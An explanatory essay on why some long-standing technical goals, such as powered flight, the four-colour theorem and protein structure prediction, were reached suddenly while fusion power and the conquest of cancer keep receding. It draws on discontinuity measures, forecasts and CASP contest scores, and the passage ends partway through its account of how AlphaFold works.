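# Why some long-standing technical goals are reached suddenly while others keep receding

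## What does it mean for a goal to fall suddenly or to keep receding?

Some technical goals stay out of reach for generations, and then someone meets them within a few years. Inventors tried to build a heavier-than-air flying machine all through the nineteenth century, and in December 1903 the Wright brothers flew one. Mathematicians failed for 124 years to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. Biochemists had spent about half a century trying to predict a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks when DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy in 2020.

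Other goals have taken far more money and labour and still have not been reached. Physicists have tried since the 1950s to get electric power from controlled fusion, the merging of light atomic nuclei that makes stars shine. The United States launched a national campaign to cure cancer in 1971. Promised dates for both goals have passed without success.

Hard technical goals may be reached through effort, in which case the unmet ones need more of it. Or they may depend on an idea or an instrument whose arrival people in the field can do little to speed up. This question is difficult to argue about without first separating the several meanings of "sudden" and "receding".

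| Goal | First stated | Serious work began | What counts as success | Outcome, or state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Around 1800 | Scattered attempts from the 1840s, intense from the 1890s | A piloted, controlled, sustained flight under power | Met in December 1903 |
| Four-colour theorem | 1852 | 1870s | A correct proof | Met in 1976 |
| Protein structure prediction | 1960s to early 1970s | 1970s, with regular blind tests from 1994 | Predictions about as accurate as laboratory measurement | Largely met in 2020 for single proteins |
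| Fusion power | Early 1950s | 1954–58, first machines | A plant that sells electricity at a competitive price | Unmet; one laser facility gets more energy out of its fuel target than the laser delivers |
| Conquest of cancer | 1971, as a US national goal | National Cancer Institute founded in 1937 | Disputed: a cure, a halved death rate, an end to cancer deaths | Unmet; US death rate down 34% from its 1991 peak by 2023 |

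Writers on technology choose these five cases because they are famous, so the cases are not a representative sample. They leave out the goals that engineers met on schedule or quietly dropped, which people rarely write about. The classification also depends partly on hindsight. In 1900, flight would have been at the bottom of the table next to fusion, and so would the four-colour theorem in 1975. The cases can show that a pattern is possible, but not how common it is.

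### What can be sudden

Success can be sudden in the sense that a goal is unmet one day and met the next, as happened in fusion research. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) tracks the scientific energy gain, Q, of fusion experiments, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel or target. No experiment had achieved a Q above 1, the point of scientific breakeven, until 5 December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California fired its lasers at a small fuel capsule and reached 1.5. By April 2025 it had reached 4.13.

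Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory that runs the facility, had been working towards this result for some sixty years, building one larger laser after another. Any goal with a pass mark is met on a particular day, however gradual the progress towards it, so the date alone is little evidence that the progress was sudden.

The path to the goal may be more informative. Studying it requires a progress measure, which is a number tracked over time on the way to the goal, and a way to size jumps in that number. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) sizes them in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the jump, or discontinuity, is 95 years.

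The answer depends heavily on which number one tracks. AI Impacts looked at airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 and found only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump when the Fairey Delta 2 jet flew in 1956. AI Impacts also looked at how fast anyone could carry a weapon across the Atlantic. On that measure the first non-stop flight across the ocean, by a First World War bomber in 1919, was a jump of 351 years. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years by then, but ships held the Atlantic record until a plane could go the whole distance. So the same machine was a leap on one measure and an unremarkable step on the other. (The airspeed series begins with the Wrights, so it can't settle whether their own flight was a jump.)

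A progress measure can fall while the goal gets closer. Fusion researchers long relied on the triple product, which is the density of the hot fuel times its temperature times how long it holds its energy. In the best shots at the National Ignition Facility, as Wurzel and Hsu explain, the fuel burns so well that it flies apart sooner, and the triple product falls as the energy gain rises.

Whether a goal seems to arrive suddenly or keep receding also depends on what experts expected. Expectations for fusion are unusually well recorded because the field's leaders made their forecasts in public. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who chaired a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955, predicted that a way to control the release of fusion energy would be found within two decades. At the second Geneva conference three years later, according to Time's *Science* (1958), Bhabha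 stood by his date, a few scientists were more hopeful, and Edward Teller of the United States guessed that success would not come before the end of the century. Fusion power in 1980 would have been later than Bhabha predicted but twenty years earlier than Teller did. Whether a success counts as a surprise therefore depends on whom one asks, and it is easy afterwards to remember only the forecasters who were wrong.

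Teller also compared fusion with flying, saying that the field was "similar to the stage at which flying was about 100 years ago" (quoted in Jacquinot, 2009, *Fifty years in fusion and the way forward*). A hundred years before 1958, flight was 45 years away. Taken literally, the comparison put fusion power at about 2003, which was too optimistic even though Teller was the pessimist.

### Slipping dates and growing costs

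The most familiar way for a goal to recede is for its promised date to move. ITER's *When fusion was almost there* quotes the hope of Amasa Bishop, who directed the American fusion programme in the 1950s, that a full-scale, power-producing device might arrive "within the next decade or two". Seventy years later, the predicted wait is not much shorter. *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reported in July that about seven in ten fusion firms still thought private companies would be selling fusion electricity by the 2030s. Firms that depend on investment have a reason to predict early dates.

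ITER, the experimental reactor that 35 nations are building in the south of France, shows this slippage. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2018 as the original date for first plasma, when the machine would first hold hot ionised gas. That was eight years after construction began. In 2016 the project's council moved the date to 2025, nine years away. In 2024 the managers proposed a new plan to start research in 2034, ten years away.

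That makes the slippage look worse than it is. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) describes the old first plasma as a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, whereas the 2034 start is for a far more complete one. Comparable milestones slipped less. Full magnetic energy moved from 2033 to 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that matters for power, moved from 2035 to 2039. In July 2026, by contrast, the builders lowered the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core into place almost six months early.

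A goal can also recede in effort, when each round of work reveals that more is needed than anyone thought. For example, at a public event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalled that John Nuckolls, who first proposed using lasers at the laboratory, had predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. The shot that finally worked took two million joules, 2,000 times as much. Nuckolls had worked with a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, and in one dimension, Budil said, "the world is very simple".

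Researchers who tried to hold the fuel with magnetic fields had much the same experience. Jacquinot describes how they cured the violent instabilities in one early type of machine, then discovered that the calmer plasma had a weaker kind that nobody had seen before. He writes that in the first decade researchers discovered new instabilities "at a depressing rate".

The two kinds of receding are distinct, because a project can run late without the problem being harder than expected. ITER's managers blamed their delays partly on the pandemic, on quality failures that forced repairs, and on overoptimistic planning. These causes are little evidence that fusion is physically harder than people believed, although the managers added that some first-of-a-kind components proved more challenging than expected. A goal can also recede in effort without its date slipping, if funders pay for the extra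 work quickly enough.

### Pass marks, scales and stages

How sudden a success looks also depends on the kind of goal. A theorem has a yes-or-no test. Before 1976 mathematicians had proved the four-colour theorem only for maps with up to a certain number of regions, and although they slowly raised that number, the theorem itself remained unproved. Flight has nearly as clear a test once people agree on what counts as flying. Protein structure prediction combines a continuous score with an agreed pass mark. The standard score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 according to how closely a predicted structure matches the measured one, and researchers came to treat about 90 as the mark for a solution.

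Cancer mortality is a graded goal, meaning that any improvement is worth having and no natural threshold marks success. People have to choose a threshold, and they argue about the choice. Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, noted that the National Cancer Institute, the main US government funder of cancer research, was aiming to halve the death rate by 2000. They compared the available measures of progress for 1962 to 1982. Annual US cancer deaths had risen by 56%, but the death rate, adjusted for a larger and older population, had risen by only 8.7%. Five-year survival had improved slightly in the 1970s, but they distrusted survival figures because wider screening adds harmless growths to the count, which raises the average. They relied instead on the age-adjusted death rate and concluded that the country was losing the fight against cancer.

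The starting year matters as much as the measure. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) gives the cancer death rate for American men as 249 per 100,000 in 1970, 280 in 1990 and 221 in 2006. The rate fell 21% from its peak but only 11% from the year before the campaign began. In 1996 the American Cancer Society set a new target of halving the 1990 rate by 2015. The American Cancer Society (2016) reported that the rate had fallen 26% by then and called the result a "glass half full".

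The cancer death rate has kept falling, and the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) puts the total drop from 1991 to 2023 at 34%. At that average pace, the rate would reach half its peak around 2040. Cancer has therefore missed two deadlines on the halving test, though it shows progress on the graded view. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) reports 4.8 million deaths averted since 1991, largely through less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

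Fusion power is a staged goal, which means researchers have to pass several tests in roughly this order. They have reached breakeven in a laser target but not in a tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic machine that ITER is a giant version of. The best tokamak result for Q, the ratio of fusion heat to heating power, dates from 1997. ITER aims for a Q of 10, with 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of heating. World Nuclear News reports that the plant may need a further 300 megawatts of electricity to run and will generate none. If a steam turbine turned about a third of ITER's heat into electricity, it would produce around 170 megawatts, less than the plant may need, so even complete success at ITER would leave the last stages undone.

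When a goal has several stages, it is easy to start talking about a different stage without noticing. Bhabha, quoted by Jacquinot, promised a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". His promise later became one of fusion electricity, which is much harder to deliver.

### Why the picture matters for an estimate

Suppose a funder is deciding whether to pay for ten more years of work on an unsolved problem. How much should past failure count against the proposal?

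In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt makes the deliberately crude assumption that each problem has a difficulty threshold D, the total effort needed to solve it completely, and that any less effort achieves nothing. Nobody knows D in advance, but a funder can spread their belief over its possible values and rule out the low ones as effort accumulates without success. A belief updated mainly on the effort already spent is an effort-based prior. The funder can use it to calculate what they want to know, the chance that the next year or the next million dollars brings success, given that none has come so far. This is the success rate per unit of effort.

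Cotton-Barratt is considering problems where people don't know even roughly how large D is, such as an economical fusion reactor or Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers. As a rule of thumb, he suggests putting no more than a 30% chance on any tenfold range of difficulty. An estimate that follows this rule must spread across more than three factors of ten. Nuckolls's figure for the laser turned out to be wrong by slightly more than three factors of ten, so a range this wide can be reasonable.

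With belief spread that widely, the chance that the next round of work succeeds depends on how large it is relative to all the work already done. Ten more years after the first ten doubles the total, while ten more after a hundred adds only a tenth. So the chance of success in any given year shrinks as the years of failure add up, though it doesn't reach zero.

All of this assumes that effort is the right thing to count, which may not be true for some goals. A funder in 1975 who looked only at the previous 123 years of work on the four-colour theorem would have given poor odds of a proof the following year, but might have given better odds after noticing that computers could now check far more cases than any person could. For cancer, the threshold assumption fails in a different way, because work that fell well short of a cure still prevented millions of deaths.

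American cancer policy began with more confidence. In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million and for the kind of "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon", as quoted on the history page *National Cancer Act of 1971*. By December, he conceded in *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* (Nixon, 1971) that biomedical research is "a notoriously uncertain enterprise" and that nobody could confidently predict its rate of progress.

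Optimism about cancer had returned by 2005, when the National Cancer Institute aimed to eliminate suffering and death from the disease by 2015. A senator asked what it would cost to do so by 2010. The institute's director, von Eschenbach (2005), answered in *Director's Update* that another $4.2 billion over five years, on top of a yearly budget of nearly $5 billion, could speed up progress, though perhaps not enough to meet the goal by 2010. The 2015 goal was missed too, and cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year.

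## How did powered flight succeed after a century of failed attempts?

By 1900, inventors had been trying and failing to achieve powered flight for a hundred years. The modern idea of an aeroplane goes back to George Cayley, an English landowner who sketched one in 1799 and published the theory ten years later. Most earlier designers had copied birds, whose wings hold them up and drive them forward in the same stroke. Cayley proposed a fixed wing, tilted slightly into the oncoming air, for lift, and a separate source of thrust. Inventors could then study wings by building gliders, without waiting for an engine.

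*The Early History of the Airplane*, a collection of the Wright brothers' own accounts, describes two schools of flight research that existed by the 1890s. Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley put engines first. Maxim, an American inventor living in England, built an 8,000-pound steam machine that had enough power to lift itself but crashed because its crew couldn't balance or steer it. He gave up after spending $100,000.

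Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, focused on gliding first. He measured the lift of curved wings, published tables that later builders relied on, and flew his own gliders, balancing them by swinging his body. He died after a crash in 1896. Wilbur Wright worked out that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years.

By the end of the decade, a government-funded French machine had failed, another glider pilot had died, and most of the remaining experimenters had reduced their efforts. The Wrights wrote that the public now classed believers in flight "with the inventors of perpetual motion".

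### Langley's Aerodrome

Langley seemed most likely to succeed. He ran the Smithsonian Institution, and in 1896 he had flown unpiloted models, one of them for nearly 4,700 feet, according to the Linda Hall Library. In 1898 the War Department agreed to pay him $50,000 for a machine that could carry a man, and he spent the first $25,000 quickly. By late 1900 he had hired Charles Manly as chief engineer, along with seven machinists and three carpenters, according to Financial History (2017).

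Manly produced a superb engine for Langley's Aerodrome. In a March 1903 letter to Langley, quoted in Daily Kos' *The Langley Aerodrome A*, he reported that it weighed 120 pounds and gave 52 horsepower. The rest of the machine was much weaker. *Langley Aerodrome A*, a text from the National Air and Space Museum, explains that Langley had scaled up his models, although their structure, aerodynamics and controls didn't suit a full-sized aircraft. On 7 October 1903 Manly rode the machine off a catapult on the roof of a houseboat and fell into the Potomac River. A second attempt on 8 December also ended in the river. Langley blamed the catapult, and the museum text agrees that it was partly to blame.

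According to IFLScience, the New York Times ran an editorial about Langley's "ridiculous fiasco" two days after the October crash. The writer supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flier, or ten thousand if the bird had no wings. *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, from the aviation enthusiasts' association EAA, quotes the editorial's conclusion that a real flying machine "might be evolved by the combined and continuous efforts of mathematicians and mechanicians", but only after "from one million to ten million years". The figure was more a joke at Langley's expense than an estimate, but the Wrights flew just 69 days after the editorial appeared.

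More serious people were pessimistic too. Simon Newcomb, probably the most eminent American astronomer of the day, argued in an article published on 22 October 1903 that a man who managed to fly wouldn't dare to stop, because he would drop as soon as he slowed down (Kelly 1943, *The Wright Brothers*). After the second crash, the Army refused Langley another $25,000. In its final report on the project, the Army warned that a useful machine still seemed to need "years of constant work and study by experts" (quoted on the history page *Rebuilding a Reputation*).

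The Wrights spent far less than Langley. Kelly, whose manuscript Orville Wright checked, puts the cash cost of building and flying their 1903 machine at under $1,000, including train fares, or under $2,000 if the brothers had paid themselves for their labour. The War Department gave Langley $50,000, at least fifty times the lower figure and twenty-five times the higher one. This comparison slightly favours the Wrights because it leaves out their three earlier gliders and what they learned from other people's failures.

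### Balance before power

Wilbur and Orville Wright made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. In a talk to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, Wilbur sorted the difficulties of flight into three groups: wings, power, and balance and steering. He thought engineers had already partly solved the first two. Once someone solved the third, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

Most builders had tried to make a machine that would right itself, for example by setting the wings in a shallow V. The Wrights thought such a machine would keep rocking and work only in calm air, so they decided to build one with no tendency to right itself and to leave the balancing to the pilot.

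The pilot then needed a stronger means of control than Lilienthal's, which was to shift his body weight. A gust pushes harder on a bigger wing, but the pilot weighs the same. So the Wrights used the force of the wind to correct the machine's balance. Cables twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other and rose, while a small surface in front tilted the nose up or down. On a bigger machine, the pilot's control would grow in proportion to the force of the gusts.

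The Wright brothers also needed practice, and they planned to get hours of it by flying their glider on a rope, like a kite, in the steady winds of Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. In 1900, the wings produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated, and they managed only about two minutes of gliding in total. For 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area, but the lift again fell far short of their calculations.

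Their calculation used a standard formula:

lift = k × V² × S × C

V is the wind speed in miles per hour and S is the wing area in square feet. The number k, known as Smeaton's coefficient, is the push in pounds on one square foot of flat plate facing a wind of one mile per hour. Its accepted value was 0.005. C is the wing's lift as a fraction of that push, and Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 for a wing tilted three degrees. With a wind of 17 miles per hour and 308 square feet of wing, the formula gives 243 pounds of lift, just enough for the glider and its pilot, who together weighed 240 pounds. In practice that wind wouldn't hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds.

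Wilbur's provisional explanation was that their wind gauge read nearly 15% high, k was at least 20% too large, and Lilienthal's figure was nearly 50% too large. These errors multiply, and the wind error counts twice because the speed is squared. Correcting them brings 243 pounds down to about 102. Wilbur also thought that stacking one wing above the other cost some lift, which would account for the rest of the difference.

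The brothers left Kitty Hawk in August 1901 close to giving up. Wilbur's forecast from that time survives in several versions. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes his own written account, in which he predicted that men would sometime fly, "but that it would not be within our lifetime". Kelly gives Orville's recollection of it as "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" The quotation site Quotewise quotes Wilbur as admitting to a forecast of fifty years, but gives no source. Wilbur would have been 84 after fifty years, so that version is consistent with his written account, and the thousand years look like Orville's embellishment.

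Wilbur probably understood the problem better than anyone alive, yet he overestimated how long it would take to solve by a factor of at least twenty. His pessimism was reasonable because he had just learned that the data everyone relied on were bad, which left more work to do than he had thought.

### Two months with a wooden box

In Chicago, Wilbur said publicly that the accepted tables contained serious errors. Kelly writes that Orville, back in the shop, worried that the mistake might be their own. He put a small test wing inside an old starch box, blew air through the box for a day, and found that the tables were wrong. The brothers then built a better wind tunnel, a box six feet long and sixteen inches square, with a fan that ran off a small gas engine. They made the measuring balance from bicycle-spoke wire and bits of hacksaw blade.

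Each test compared the lift of a model wing with the force of the same airstream on a flat plate, so two of the three sources of error, the wind speed and Smeaton's coefficient, did not affect the result. The brothers tried more than 200 wing shapes at a range of angles and finished before Christmas. They found that long, narrow wings work better than short, wide ones, and that the deep curves and sharp front edges other builders favoured were a mistake.

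The Wright brothers designed their 1902 glider from the new tables. Kelly estimated that it would have needed less than half the power of any earlier glider to stay up. But it still had a dangerous fault that the brothers had noticed in 1901. Twisting the wings sometimes made the glider tip the wrong way, because the steeper wing met more resistance, slowed down and sank. They had missed this in the kite tests because the ropes kept both wings moving at the same speed.

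The Wrights added a fixed upright tail to their 1902 glider. It helped, but about one glide in fifty ended in a sideways spin into the sand. Orville worked out that once the glider began to slide sideways, the fixed tail made the turn worse. He proposed a tail that could swivel, and Wilbur suggested linking it to the cables that twisted the wings. The pilot could now control all three ways an aircraft can turn: roll (one wing drops), pitch (the nose rises or falls), and yaw (the nose swings left or right).

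The Wrights made nearly 1,000 glides that September and October. Even at ten seconds each, that comes to almost three hours in the air, more than half of Lilienthal's total over five years.

The Wright brothers added power last, whereas Langley had started with it. They had hoped to borrow propeller theory from marine engineers, but the engineers designed by trial and error. Kelly explains that this works for boats because even a poor propeller moves a boat a little, whereas an aeroplane with too little thrust doesn't leave the ground. So the brothers treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and applied their own tables to it. They calculated that it would take 305 revolutions to produce 100 pounds of thrust, and measured 302. The propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved.

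Car makers declined to supply an engine, so the Wrights and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built their own and had it running on the bench in six weeks. It gave about 12 horsepower. They later learned that an engine that size should have produced more than twice as much, but they had planned on only eight.

### From 12 seconds to 38 minutes

| Flight | Time in the air | Distance over the ground |
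|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1903, first (Orville) | 12 seconds | 120 feet |
| 17 December 1903, second (Wilbur) | Just over 12 seconds | About 195 feet |
| 17 December 1903, third (Orville) | 15 seconds | Just over 200 feet |
| 17 December 1903, fourth (Wilbur) | 59 seconds | 852 feet |
| 26 September 1905 | 18 minutes 9 seconds | 11⅛ miles |
| 29 September 1905 | 19 minutes 55 seconds | 12 miles |
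| 3 October 1905 | 25 minutes 5 seconds | 15¼ miles |
| 4 October 1905 | 33 minutes 17 seconds | 20¾ miles |
| 5 October 1905 | 38 minutes 3 seconds | 24⅕ miles |

The first flights covered less distance over the ground than through the air because the brothers were flying into a wind of more than 20 miles an hour. Orville's 120 feet over the ground was about 540 feet through the air. After the fourth flight, a gust rolled the parked machine over and wrecked it.

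The Wright brothers spent the next two years at a cow pasture outside Dayton learning to turn. In 1904 they flew for only 45 minutes in total, but on 20 September Wilbur flew the first full circle. The last flight in the table ended because the fuel ran out.

Hardly anyone noticed the Wrights' progress at first. According to Kelly, a Dayton editor who heard that the longest 1903 flight had lasted 57 seconds, a figure shortened by a telegraph error, replied that it might have been worth printing only if it had lasted 57 minutes. In January 1906 Scientific American still called the Wrights' performances "fabled", arguing that reporters would surely have found out about them. In December it accepted that they were real. The public therefore missed the years of gradual improvement and first saw the aeroplane when it was nearly finished, which made its arrival seem more sudden than it was.

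### What was abrupt?

The brothers' flying improved fairly smoothly, and in December 1903 their gradual gains first produced a powered flight. The 59-second flight that month was not their longest time in the air, since they had glided for over a minute earlier that autumn. It covered 852 feet, and their best glides of 1902 had already passed 600. The speed of their machines rose from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to 34 in 1904 and 38 in 1905.

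Knowledge of wings advanced suddenly over about two months in 1901, through the Wrights' wind tunnel tests. Others could have run such tests earlier, since British experimenters had built a wind tunnel thirty years before and it took only a fan and a box to make one. But they had no good reason to distrust the published lift tables until the Wrights built large gliders and measured how much they lifted.

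In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a 2021 essay on forecasting AI, Kokotajlo plots engine power per unit of weight over time and finds that it climbed steadily, reaching the level of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. He concludes that engine progress determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, though insight and experiment determined who invented it. He guessed at this pattern before he saw the data, which counts in its favour, but the data are rough. Many of the steam figures are for whole locomotives, and the muscle figure comes from a single species of bird.

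Langley's failure shows that a light engine wasn't enough. His engine weighed about 2.3 pounds per horsepower and the Wrights' nearly 13, so his produced more than five times as much power per pound, yet his aircraft crashed into the river twice. The power a machine needs also depends on its design. If the Wrights' wings halved the power required and their propellers were a third better, a builder with older designs would have needed roughly 32 horsepower to do what they did with 12. In 1903 very few engines produced that much power at so little weight. As engines improved, cruder aeroplanes would have begun to fly anyway.

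This is more or less what happened in Europe. Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew 220 metres in November 1906 with a 50-horsepower engine. He had four times the Wrights' power but flew slightly less far than they had in 1903. In August 1907 Louis Blériot flew about 150 metres in a machine that had one pair of wings behind the other, like Langley's Aerodrome. Henri Farman flew Europe's first officially observed one-kilometre circuit in January 1908, more than three years after Wilbur's circle.

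Many people attempted powered flight. Ingenium's *Sorry, but no, the Wright brothers did not really invent the airplane* surveys, in four instalments, the piloted, powered machines that people built or tested before 17 December 1903. But European experimenters weren't fully independent of the Wrights, because Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who had watched the brothers glide, described their gliders to a Paris audience in 1903.

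Kelly maintains that nobody could have built a practical flying machine without the wind-tunnel results. The European flights make that hard to believe, at least for short hops. I would tentatively put the Wrights' lead over everyone else at a few years for getting off the ground and somewhat longer for controlled turns.

Money was a poor measure of the effort that mattered. Maxim and Langley had spent at least $150,000 between them, and the Wrights' powered machine added about 1% to that. Judged by so small an addition to total spending, the brothers would have seemed to have almost no chance of success, but their odds would have looked much better if judged by hours of practice in the air, which Wilbur thought was the real shortage.

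### Why the Atlantic record jumped

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in June 1919, produced the 351-year jump in crossing speed mentioned earlier. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots by AI Impacts' figures. The fastest liner had averaged about 26 knots in 1909. The bomber was about 80 knots faster, while liners had been gaining only about a fifth of a knot a year.

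Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, an update on AI Impacts' survey of sudden jumps in progress, shows how gradual progress in aeroplanes produced a jump in the speed of ocean crossings. The Wrights' 1903 machine had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to stand out.

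The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane could fly only 852 feet, and crossing the Atlantic meant flying about 1,600 miles, some 10,000 times as far. By October 1905 the Wrights had increased their distance 150-fold. Other builders took almost fourteen more years to achieve the remaining 66-fold increase. Aeroplanes became about four times as fast in that time, but this gain didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until Alcock and Brown flew across, when all of it appeared at once.

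Anyone who plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes in 1912 could have seen that a large jump was coming, but the date would have been harder to predict. The Daily Mail offered a large cash prize for flying across the Atlantic, then suspended the contest during the First World War. Meanwhile, Vickers developed the bomber that Alcock and Brown later flew across the ocean.

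## Did AlphaFold solve protein structure prediction in one step?

Researchers in protein structure prediction have taken the same kind of blind test every two years since 1994. This gives the field a much better record of its progress than flight has for the years before 1903, which historians have to piece together from scattered attempts. We can use the test scores to check how sudden AlphaFold 2's success was.

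A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. The chain can have a few dozen to several thousand links, called residues, and it usually folds into a particular three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading a protein's sequence is cheap, but measuring its shape usually means growing the protein into a crystal and scattering X-rays off it, or imaging frozen copies with an electron microscope. Either method can take years.

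In the 1950s and 1960s, the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen gave people a reason to think they could work out a protein's shape without measuring it. He unfolded an enzyme with chemicals, and when he removed them it refolded and worked again, so its amino acid sequence had to determine its shape. Anfinsen hypothesized that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which is roughly the most stable one. If he was right, anyone who could calculate the energies could work out the shape.

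In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that proteins can't fold by trying shapes at random, because there are too many. If each residue can take only three positions, a chain of 100 residues has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At ten trillion shapes a second, the chain would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all, yet many real proteins fold in seconds or less. For the same reason, a computer can't find a protein's structure by checking every shape.

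Levinthal's argument rules out only blind search for a protein's structure. The number of wrong structures matters much less if we can tell from the data which parts of the chain belong together.

### How the contest works

The blind test is called CASP, for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just measured or are about to measure, and give competitors only the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to send in predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. Competitors can't tune their methods to the answers because the answers aren't public yet. In 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries sent in over 67,000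 predictions.

Some targets are much easier to predict than others. If a protein resembles one whose structure researchers have already measured, that structure can serve as a template. The hardest targets have no detectable resemblance to any known structure.

To compute GDT_TS, the standard score, a program lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds the percentage of residues that are within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of where they should be. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the results:

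GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 50% of the residues are within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 77.5. A rough prediction therefore gets partial credit, but a score above 90 requires most residues to be almost exactly right.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds prediction programs, gives a guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). A random guess scores about 20, a prediction with the right overall layout about 50, and one with an accurate layout about 70. Scores exceed 90 only when the small details are also right. Measured structures contain errors, so even a perfect method would rarely score 100.

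### Two jumps in four years

| Contest | Best score on the hardest targets | Main advance in method |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 40 | Better guesses at which residues touch, from related sequences |
| 2018 | Under 60 | AlphaFold 1 and other deep neural networks |
| 2020 | 87.0 | AlphaFold 2 |

The scores come from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020), which also gives AlphaFold 2's median score over all the 2020 targets, easy and hard, as 92.4. People often quote that number next to the 2018 score, which makes the jump look bigger than it was. On the hardest targets alone, the score rose by a little under 30 points. Kryshtafovych and colleagues use a slightly different series, with the best prediction from any group for each target. Its trend line for the most difficult proteins rose from just above 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020.

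Even if the field had started at the level of random guessing in 1994, it had gained only about 20 points on the hardest targets by 2016, less than one point a year. At that pace, the gain between 2016 and 2018 would have taken about twenty years, and the gain between 2018 and 2020 about thirty. At the 2016 to 2018 pace, however, the 2020 gain would have taken only about three years. These figures are crude, since the targets change every time and the last points on the scale are probably harder to gain than the middle ones. Still, progress had clearly sped up before AlphaFold 2 appeared.

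AlphaFold 2 still surprised the experts. After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi forecast a median score of between 70 and 90 in 2022, and he privately expected that most targets would not pass 90 until the late 2020s. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he assumed it had scored about 80. By his reckoning, the program arrived about eight years early.

By 2018, the field had met an older standard for solving the problem. A score above 50 usually means the predicted fold is right, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the 2018 results were already a solution "to the problem as classically defined, for most targets". Most people date the solution to 2020 because by then they wanted accuracy that rivalled laboratory experiments.

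AlphaFold 2's lead over its competitors was very large. CASP ranks groups by z-score, the number of standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) between a group's score on a target and the average score. CASP's *TS Analysis* adds up the z-scores for 92 protein pieces and limits how much one terrible prediction can lower a group's total. AlphaFold 2 got 244.0, or 2.65 standard deviations above average per piece. The runner-up, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, got 90.8, or 0.99 per piece.

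A z-score only compares competitors with one another, so it doesn't measure how good the winner was in absolute terms. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's own account of the contest, reports that the best of AlphaFold 2's five attempts scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 pieces and above 70 on 87.

Laboratories also learned from the predictions. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's report from the results meeting, describes a team that had spent about two years trying to work out the structure of a membrane protein from its X-ray data. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, the team finished in hours. Another team compared its structure with the prediction, went back to its data and found it had made a small mistake. These cases are more convincing than the scores, because a method that only reproduced known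 structures would be unlikely to reveal an error in a new one.

Without DeepMind, the 2020 contest would still have shown good progress, though not a solution. Other groups had also passed AlphaFold 1's 2018 level, and even the automatic servers had roughly matched it. The runner-up was about where AlQuraishi had expected the field to be in 2022.

However, two other leading groups, Baker's and Yang Zhang's, had adopted many of AlphaFold 1's ideas, as the Oxford Protein Informatics Group explains. Their 2020 scores were therefore probably higher than the field would have managed without DeepMind. Europe's early flights similarly owed something to Chanute's description of the Wrights' gliders.

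### How AlphaFold turns sequences into a shape

AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. The same protein exists in many species with small differences in its sequence. Suppose a negatively charged residue sits next to a positively charged one in the folded protein, and their attraction helps hold the shape together. If a mutation makes the negative one positive, the two repel each other, and the protein may not fold properly. A second mutation that makes the other residue negative restores the attraction. Over millions of years, residues that touch therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart along the chain.

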